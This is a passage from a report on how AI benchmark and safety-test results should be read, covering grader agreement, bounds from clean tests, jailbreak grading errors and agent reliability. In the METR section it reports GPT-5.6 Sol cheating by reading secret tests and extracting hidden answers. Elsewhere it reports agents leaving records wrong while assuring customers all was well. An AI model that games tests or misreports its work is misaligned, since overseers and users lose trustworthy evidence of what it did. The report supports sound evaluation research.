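The firm now has direct evidence for using the product on termination clauses, with this database and this review procedure. It has not shown that the developer's benchmark predicts anything about legal work, so the developer could not fairly cite the firm's success as proof that the benchmark works. The firm tested only one product, so the benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests and cannot explain why only some memos were defective. To connect the two studies, the firm would have to test several products with different benchmark scores on the same requests. Reynolds calls the relationship between the studies "replacement", because the firm's evidence takes the place of the inference from the benchmark.

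A reader who ignores such gaps can reach a badly wrong conclusion. Reynolds imagines one study in which a model answers 90% of a benchmark's legal questions correctly, and another in which lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a product's drafts. Neither study measures omissions. If the product fails to find an important case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the final memos will be defective, though a reader of the two studies might conclude that nearly all are sound.

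Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted legal databases, without published tests of their output. Reynolds cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, who found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated in answers to more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

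Studies can also match in all five fields and still give a wrong prediction when someone combines them. Let B be a product's benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. The chance of a given final result for a product with a given score is

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. A study of human review usually gives P(Z | D), the average result of review for all the products together. Using it here assumes that reviewers do equally well with every product's defects.

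Suppose a high-scoring product makes 10 defective drafts in 100 and a low-scoring one makes 40, and reviewers catch 45 of these 50 defective drafts, or 90%. If that rate held for each product, one defective memo would remain from the high-scoring product and four from the other. But the high-scoring product's defects may be missing cases, which are hard to notice, while the other's are invented citations, which are easy to check. If reviewers catch only five of the 10 omissions and all 40 inventions, the high-scoring product ends up with five defective memos and the other with none, despite its better benchmark score and better drafts.

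A developer can help others spot such problems by keeping results for individual questions. Reynolds cites a 2026 study in which Zhang, Koyejo and Yang added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the scores before and after. In the median comparison, scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven percentage points on average, but the overall score changed by less than one point because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A customer whose work resembled the questions where scores fell could not tell this from the average.

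The audit has limits, some of which Reynolds acknowledges. The auditor has to think of the differences that might matter, and can make a failed claim pass by narrowing it. Nobody has yet tested whether people who use the audit make better decisions. Its most useful product may be the list of five fields, which a buyer can fill in without special training.

### How reliable is the marking?

All these inferences start from a score, so they also depend on who or what marked the answers. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact match with a correct answer for at least some of the marking. Language models did some of the marking for 17.1%, and people did some for 13.0%.

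When people or models grade answers, testers usually check whether different graders agree. The plain rate of agreement can mislead because graders sometimes agree by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two graders, corrects for this. If two graders with those pass rates agree on 90% of answers, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

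Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Others used an unsuitable measure, such as Cohen's kappa, which assumes the same two graders throughout, for a panel whose members changed. Caban picked the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is in the field. For scores used to decide whether to release a system, he proposes a minimum of 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works with any number of graders.

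Graders can agree closely and still be wrong, because they can share a mistake. This is a particular worry when several language models judge answers, since they may have learned the same habits from similar training data. A fixed rule can also be consistently wrong. Caban cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test, and rerunning the marking would have given the same result. A better check on any grader is to compare its marks with those of qualified people, as OpenAI did for HealthBench.

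Many agent tests also use a language model to play the customer. Caban describes research by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared simulated customers with real ones from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on a set of online shopping tasks. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer, which is more than many of the gaps that developers advertise between competing models. The simulations understated agents' success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. The agents did consistently worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

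Caban suggests that errors in the tasks, the simulated users and the marking multiply. A test that keeps 70% of its validity at the first stage, 80% at the second and 75% at the third ends up with 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). The warning is sensible, but the calculation needs caution because it treats validity as a quantity that can be measured at each stage and lost independently. Caban calls the model a heuristic and could not put a figure on the marking stage for any of the five test set-ups he examined.

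### When a benchmark is a useful proxy

Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything people will ask of it, so evaluations must rely partly on proxies. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, defends benchmarks on these grounds. They also give everyone the same measure and help developers find out which methods work. For a high score to indicate wider ability, Nguyen argues, the model must not have trained on the test data, and it must have learned the intended concept rather than a shortcut. In a well-known example, image classifiers recognised cows on grass far more reliably than cows on a beach. A benchmark also becomes a worse proxy when developers train towards the score itself.

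Benchmarks are often better at ranking models than at predicting how well any of them will do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports this pattern for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A model's error rate on ImageNet is a poor guide to its error rate on other sets of images, but models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on those sets too. This makes sense if a new set of images is harder for every model by a similar amount, because all the scores then fall while their order stays roughly the same.

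Research on language has produced similar results. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports that changing the mix of test data changed models' scores more than their rankings. *SHELF* (2026) compared 24 embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting, and found that their ranking on an artificial library catalogue was similar to their rankings on two collections of real texts.

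Rankings are most reliable when the gaps between scores are large, and small gaps may mean nothing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from its known scores. The predictions put pairs of models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their true scores differed by at least five points, and 88.0% of the time when they differed by at least two. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ranked 39 models overall but clearly separated only six of the 38 neighbouring pairs. The leader was statistically level with nine other models.

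Most of this evidence compares tests with other tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), for example, reports that model rankings on agent leaderboards agreed with "external" performance, but the external figures were benchmark scores from other sources. Such agreement makes it less likely that a ranking is an accident of one test set-up, but it is weaker evidence of how users would rank the models by helpfulness.

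The ranking of two models can also reverse from one test set to another. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) compares two programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same thing. One scored higher on four of five test sets. On the fifth, a set of literary texts, the other scored higher, by 65.5 to 64.3, possibly because it identified fewer references and the people who labelled that set had marked only some kinds. The paper argues that a ranking is a measurement and needs the same evidence of validity as a score. In a more serious example, Jung and colleagues' questionnaires ranked models in the wrong order for sexism and racism.

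A ranking is most useful to someone who has already decided to use a model and is choosing between candidates with clearly different scores on tasks like their own. It is much less useful for deciding whether to use one at all. If two models score 90% and 80% on a benchmark but complete 60% and 50% of a firm's real tasks, the benchmark ranks them correctly, but neither is good enough if the firm needs 95%.

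## What failure rate can a clean test rule out?

Some safety tests record no failures. GPT-6 Astra, for example, never went beyond its permitted targets in the test OpenAI designed to provoke that behaviour. But a model that fails occasionally can also pass every trial by luck, so readers need to know how high the true failure rate could still be. If the prompts are independent and the marking is correct, that upper limit depends on the number of trials.

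### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all prompts of some kind, and a tester picks n of those prompts at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

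AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3/520, or about 0.58%. The result is compatible with up to about 5,800 harmful answers in a million comparable conversations. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts without a failure.

The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the test result, and the most likely rate may be far lower. If similar models failed on one prompt in 10,000, a clean run of 520 prompts is no reason to raise the estimate to one in 174. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including such prior knowledge in the estimate, because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation.

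*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several bounds gives a total that is too pessimistic. Suppose an agent's job has ten steps, and each step passes its own test of 520 trials without a failure. Adding the ten bounds gives a failure rate of up to 5.8% for the job. But if every step failed at its upper limit, ten clean tests would be almost impossible. Taken together, the tests put the 95% bound for the whole job at about 0.58%.

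### How much should a clean result change a reader's mind?

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) instead compares two hypotheses about a model. The paper is a preprint, and Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, but readers can check its main formulas with a calculator.

Under the worse hypothesis, the model gives harmful answers at a rate p. Under the better one, the rate is half that, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim, according to Kaur. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by

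[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

This factor is the likelihood ratio, the chance of the result under the worse hypothesis divided by its chance under the better one. If the worse rate, p, is 1%, it takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds of the worse hypothesis (139 by the approximation 2 ln 2 / p). If p is one in 100,000, it takes 138,629. The middle columns of the table show how a test of 520 prompts would change these odds.

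| Worse rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Divided by 13.7 | Divided by 6.8 | 138 |
| 0.1% | Divided by 1.3 | Multiplied by 1.5 | 1,386 |
| 0.01% | Divided by 1.03 | Multiplied by 1.9 | 13,862 |
| 0.001% | Divided by 1.003 | Multiplied by 2.0 | 138,629 |

In the first row, even one failure is evidence for the safer hypothesis, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts on average, and a model with a 0.5% rate between two and three times. In the last row, a clean result is likely under both hypotheses, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the worse one. For a test of this size, Kaur calculates that a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the worse rate is about 0.13%. Below that rate, a single failure is the stronger evidence.

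A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, an ability that no number of clean results can rule out. For a catastrophic harm, that may matter more than the exact failure rate.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should approve the release only if the odds of the worse hypothesis fall to 1 to 100 or lower. That takes 915 clean prompts if the worse rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as a practical limit, a clean test cannot even halve the odds if the worse rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that failures involving weapons are that rare, since their rates are largely unmeasured.

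These numbers also depend on the choice of hypotheses. Halving the odds of a 1% failure rate takes 69 clean prompts if the alternative is a model that never fails, but about 690 if the alternative is a rate of 0.9%. A claim that a test "halved the odds" means little unless the developer gives both rates.

At the same harm rates, showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than judging a single model. A tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur puts the chance at 23% with AdvBench's 520 prompts.

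### Why a high attack success rate can be weak evidence

The same reasoning applies when people or programs try to make a model misbehave. The rates that matter are how often an attack works on an unsafe model and how often it works on an acceptably safe one.

| Success against an unsafe model | Success against a safe model | Effect of one failed attack on the odds that the model is unsafe | Effect of one successful attack |
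|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Divided by 9 | Multiplied by 9 |
| 90% | 85% | Divided by 1.5 | Multiplied by 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | None | None |

Kaur's rates are illustrative and do not describe real attacks. All three attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models, but only the first separates unsafe models from safe ones well. Five failures of the second attack would be weaker evidence of safety than a single failure of the first.

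A tester can estimate the first rate by running the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Estimating the second requires a model known to be acceptably safe, which is harder to establish. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asks more generally when attack success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety. According to Kaur's summary, it concludes that published rates rarely meet the conditions for a fair comparison.

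Counting every message as a trial would exaggerate the evidence. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires someone to start again without using what the first revealed.

### Repeated and related prompts

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others too, so extra versions add less information than new requests would.

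Statisticians estimate the loss with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If 520 prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The test is then worth about 274 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.58% to roughly 1.1%. Kaur warns that this method is only approximate and recommends a statistical model that represents the families directly. Because every result in a clean test is the same, the data contain no information about the correlation, and the tester has to take it from other tests or assume a cautious value.

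Asking the same prompt several times raises a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer. But Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and did not report how many were harmful. The share of harmful answers, which is closer to what users experience, could have been from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

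When a test does produce some failures, its score usually comes with a standard error, which measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. (For a clean test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is one reason to use the rule of three instead.) Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to correct the standard error when questions come in groups:

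SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here sᵢ is the score on a question, s̄ is the average score, and the sum pairs each question with every other question in its group. If the model tends to get whole groups right or wrong, most of the products in the sum are positive and the standard error grows.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, applied the correction to results from the company's models. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. This widens the 95% margin from about ±0.9 to ±2.6 points, which is roughly the precision of 1,000 independent questions. For MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled, from 0.86 to 1.62 points. For RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10%. Because the effect varies this much, a tester has to measure it for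 each test.

Miller also warned against treating repeated answers to one question as separate questions. Averaging them makes the score for that question more precise but does not make up for having few questions. A software library, *evalci* (2026), makes these calculations easy to run. Its documentation says that every method in it is decades old, so a lack of suitable methods does not explain why many reports omit these calculations.

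### Errors by the grader

A clean result can also mean that the grader missed the failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relationship between the true failure rate and the rate a grader reports:

reported rate = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true rate.

If a grader never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the failures, a clean run of 520 prompts gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1.15% instead of 0.58%. If the grader catches no failures, the test places no limit on the rate.

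*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) reports a case close to this extreme. The study combined 100 harmful requests with nine known types of jailbreak, collected a model's 900 answers, and had eight language models grade them. One grader, Llama-3.1-8B, classified none of the answers as complying with the harmful request. By the rule of three, that would put the true rate below 0.33%. But the five larger graders classified between 7.4% and 19.9% of the same answers as complying. The study has no definitive set of correct labels, but people who graded a small sample put the figure at about 28%. This suggests that the larger graders were closer to the true rate.

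Llama-3.1-8B still agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of the answers, because most were obvious refusals. It labelled most of the answers it missed "evasive", which the instructions described partly in terms of fiction and roleplay. Bin Safi suggests that the small graders reacted to the style of an answer and overlooked harmful instructions inside a story. Printing the number of answers under each label would have exposed the problem with no extra effort, because a count of 180 evasive answers and no compliant ones is a good reason to read the evasive ones.

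Graders can also mistake safe answers for unsafe ones, as language models tended to do in a test of eight open-weight models reported in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model would receive about five flags in 520 prompts. A single reported failure is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked it. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

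Testers can estimate a grader's error rates by having people mark some of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction for these errors, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the estimated rates. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a grader's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so testers cannot in general apply rates estimated on one agent to another.

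### Prompts unlike real use

The rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. A model that fails only on requests in a language the test leaves out will get a clean result however many prompts the tester adds in other languages.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. The comparison used two measures of similarity, one based on the words in the prompts and the other on their meaning. The benchmark prompts scored more than three times as high when compared with each other (0.18 and 0.19) as when compared with the user queries (0.057 and 0.055).

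This gap is expected because most people do not ask a chatbot for help with crimes, and a safety test has to focus on those who do. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers only ordinary use, and that the benchmarks could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble real attacks. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

The gap does matter for the figure of 5,800 harmful answers in a million. Suppose one real conversation in 1,000 resembles an AdvBench prompt, so that a million conversations include 1,000 such cases. A clean test would rule out more than about six harmful answers among those 1,000, but it would set no limit on failures in the other 999,000.

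### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer to each, but 74.0% at least once when it gave 10,000 varied answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

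Some of these may be grading errors. A grader that raised one false alarm per 10,000 answers would wrongly flag at least one answer to about 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were less common than that for this model, but the exact percentages are still somewhat uncertain.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. The researchers estimated that the model Phi-4 had less than a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For one rewording with the same meaning, the chance was 19%.

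Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict failures that a test was too small to reveal. They first estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce the harmful behaviour, including prompts that have not yet produced it. They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to follow a straight line when plotted against that score, and they extend this line to larger numbers of prompts.

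Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-100 chance. The line then predicts a 10% chance for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 32% for the worst in 100,000. Evaluators could therefore see no failures in a test of 1,000 prompts and still have reason to expect serious trouble after release.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and compared them with results from much larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Of all these forecasts, 34% were too low, which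 is the more dangerous error.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error for a decision about release. If the forecast is one failure in 10,000 answers, a million answers could contain anywhere from 10 to 1,000 failures. Most of the misuse tests also measured the chance of one particular sentence, such as a statement that mixing two named household products makes chlorine gas, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

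Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, and they did not test what happens when users' requests change after release. The forecast depends on only ten prompts, so a different sample can change it considerably.

Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed for the first step. They altered a model's internal workings to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer to correct for the change. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, but the method requires access to the model's parameters. They also made accurate forecasts for requests outside their test sample. However, those requests came from a random split of 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, so most questions probably appeared in both halves. Forecasting results for reworded questions is easier than predicting how a model will handle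 new subjects.

Other methods search for the inputs where a model is most likely to fail, then correct for having chosen them. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports standard errors of about 1% of the estimate for failure rates between 0.1% and 0.01%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) divides a rare failure into stages. If one prompt in ten produces an unusually long answer, and one in ten of those produces an extremely long one, the combined rate is one in 100. The method can work with as few as 200 answers and needs no access to the model's internals. But it generates artificial prompts from a mathematical formula, and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Developers can get closer to real use by replaying past conversations with a new model, although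 Eshra and colleagues note that these estimates become imprecise when failures are very rare.

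## Does a high capability score mean reliable work?

In ordinary work, many failures are common enough to count. An agent that issues refunds might fail on one request in three. A shop that wants to leave it unattended needs to know whether it always fails on the same kinds of request or on a different third each day, but the average score is the same either way.

### At least one success, or success every time

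Suppose an agent has a chance p of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In k attempts:

- chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- chance of success every time = pᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it has only a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in all eight.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight attempted repairs and keep one that works. A customer-service agent usually gets one attempt with each customer, so a shop should care more about pass^k. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents handle customers' requests.

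Two agents can both average 90% and differ greatly on pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all k attempts. If one has a 90% chance on every task, its pass^8 is 43%. If the other always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. The second agent is much easier to use, because a firm can find out which tasks it fails and give them to staff.

Testers estimate pass^k for each task and then average the results. *WRIT* (2026) gives a standard formula. If c of n trials succeeded, the estimate for a task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only successes. With 18 successes in 20 trials, the estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 35%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) instead raises the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 43% for the same trials. Readers who compare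 two pass^k figures should check that both testers used the same formula.

### How consistent are current agents?

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times. A language model played the customer and gave some facts only when the agent asked for them. A program then inspected the company's records, and the attempt counted as a success only if the agent had made every required change and no others.

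| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks completed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra completed nearly half the tasks every time and Kimi-K3 fewer than a fifth. Claude Opus 5's average was eight points higher than Astra's, but the share of tasks it completed every time was less than one point higher. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time, with an average of 52%, so its developer could truthfully advertise any of the three figures.

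The results also show that failures are concentrated in certain tasks. If Opus 5 had had a 66.5% chance of completing each task, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). There must be many tasks that it nearly always completes and others that it usually fails. Even 20 successes in 20 attempts at a task are limited evidence of reliability, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

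The kind of business mattered as much as the model. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 68.6% of attempts at retail tasks but 8.3% at car insurance tasks. Opus 5 had the best overall average but scored 50.0% on travel bookings, compared with 68.1% for the older GPT-5.4. A hotel that chose between these two by overall average would have picked the one that was worse at bookings.

On average, about 80% of a model's failures involved trouble with tools. Typically, a lookup or update failed and the agent did not recover, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent made a change that left the records wrong, in some cases while telling the customer that all was well. Those failures may be the most harmful, because nobody has a reason to look for them. Failures that left the records wrong made up 27.8% of the total for o3-pro and only 2.0% for Opus 5.

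Li and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, with invented records and a customer who always cooperates. An agent could well be less consistent with real customers, because they change their minds and give wrong details.

Partial credit can hide incomplete work, as *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows. Its 100 tasks are change requests that engineers wrote for existing software projects. The median request is 148 words long, and the engineer's own solution changes 471 lines of code. Seven models attempted each task five times. A program gave marks for each requirement met, capped the mark if an essential requirement was missing, and on some tasks gave zero for violations such as altering the project's own tests.

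Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0%, but fewer than 4% of its attempts earned full marks, so its score is not the share of jobs it finished. On 80 of the 100 tasks, none of the seven models earned full marks on all five attempts.

Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final tasks because they were difficult for current models, so a model would do better than these figures on an ordinary mix of requests. The researchers work for Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers and so has some commercial interest in the subject. They have published 24 of the tasks, with the programs that mark them, so outsiders can check those.

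### Are newer models more consistent?

Average scores have risen quickly, but consistency may have improved more slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web research and work with files, and on 26 tasks from τ-bench. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, resistance to small disturbances, and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. Over two years of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

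That slow progress may be partly due to how Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency. If an agent completes a task with frequency p, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that goes from never completing a task to completing it four times in five therefore drops from 1 to 0.36, although it has become far more useful. They chose this measure to separate reliability from ability, but a buyer who wants the work done needs both.

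Their other results are easier to apply. They made tools fail at random during the test, and most models coped well. When they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, many models did worse, some by much more than others. A firm cannot control how its customers phrase a request, so it should expect some of this drop in performance in use.

The researchers also asked each model how confident it was in its finished work. On average, recent models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate than older models' was, but on GAIA it was not noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures. An employee who checks only the answers a model is unsure about would therefore still miss many errors. The study covers two benchmarks with one harness each, so the trend could differ for other kinds of work.

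### Time horizons

METR's time horizon also depends on a choice of success rate. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR collects more than 100 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them, recording how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent takes, which is usually much less time than a person would need.

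On the tasks METR used in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. A user who needed it to succeed four times in five, rather than half the time, would have had to keep to tasks about a tenth as long. METR fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of task length, and extending that curve gives horizons of roughly 7 minutes at 90% and 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is unreliable. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

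GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. That chance is an average across tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Results on the business tasks cluster in the same way.

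METR's human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so a two-hour task may correspond to less than two hours of an employee's work. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the work as a whole.

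Horizons from different dates may not be comparable. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

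| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. For someone deciding whether to give the model work, 11.3 hours is the most relevant estimate, because software that passes its tests by reading them in advance does not do its job. That estimate is less useful as a limit on what the model could do if it tried to solve every task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why that interval is so wide.

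METR still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, but it based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How the test set-up changes a score

Changing only the harness can raise a model's score from middling to nearly perfect. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that treats every developer's model alike, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the material available to it as it works. Both scores can be correct because they measure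 different systems. The 62.7% is the one to use when comparing Astra with another company's model. Someone who builds a product with OpenAI's features may get better results than that score suggests, though neither score measures performance on office work.

Rankings can change as well. Vrdoljak and colleagues note that only 0.9 points separated the best and worst of Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on DeepSWE, another test of original programming tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models score from about 33% to 67.3%. DeepSWE gives every model a single tool and marks each attempt pass or fail, while ExpertCrowd-SWE uses each developer's own tool format and gives partial credit. Selecting difficult tasks for ExpertCrowd-SWE may also have lowered some models' scores more than others'. A buyer who saw only the DeepSWE scores would reasonably choose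 the cheapest of the four, but could regret it if their work resembled the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks.

Sometimes the questions themselves are faulty. SWE-bench, for years the best-known coding benchmark, gives a model problems that programmers have already fixed in public software and marks each attempt with the tests that came with the original fix. Those tests can reject a good solution that works differently, and models may have seen the original fix in training. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of the problems, which people screened for such faults.

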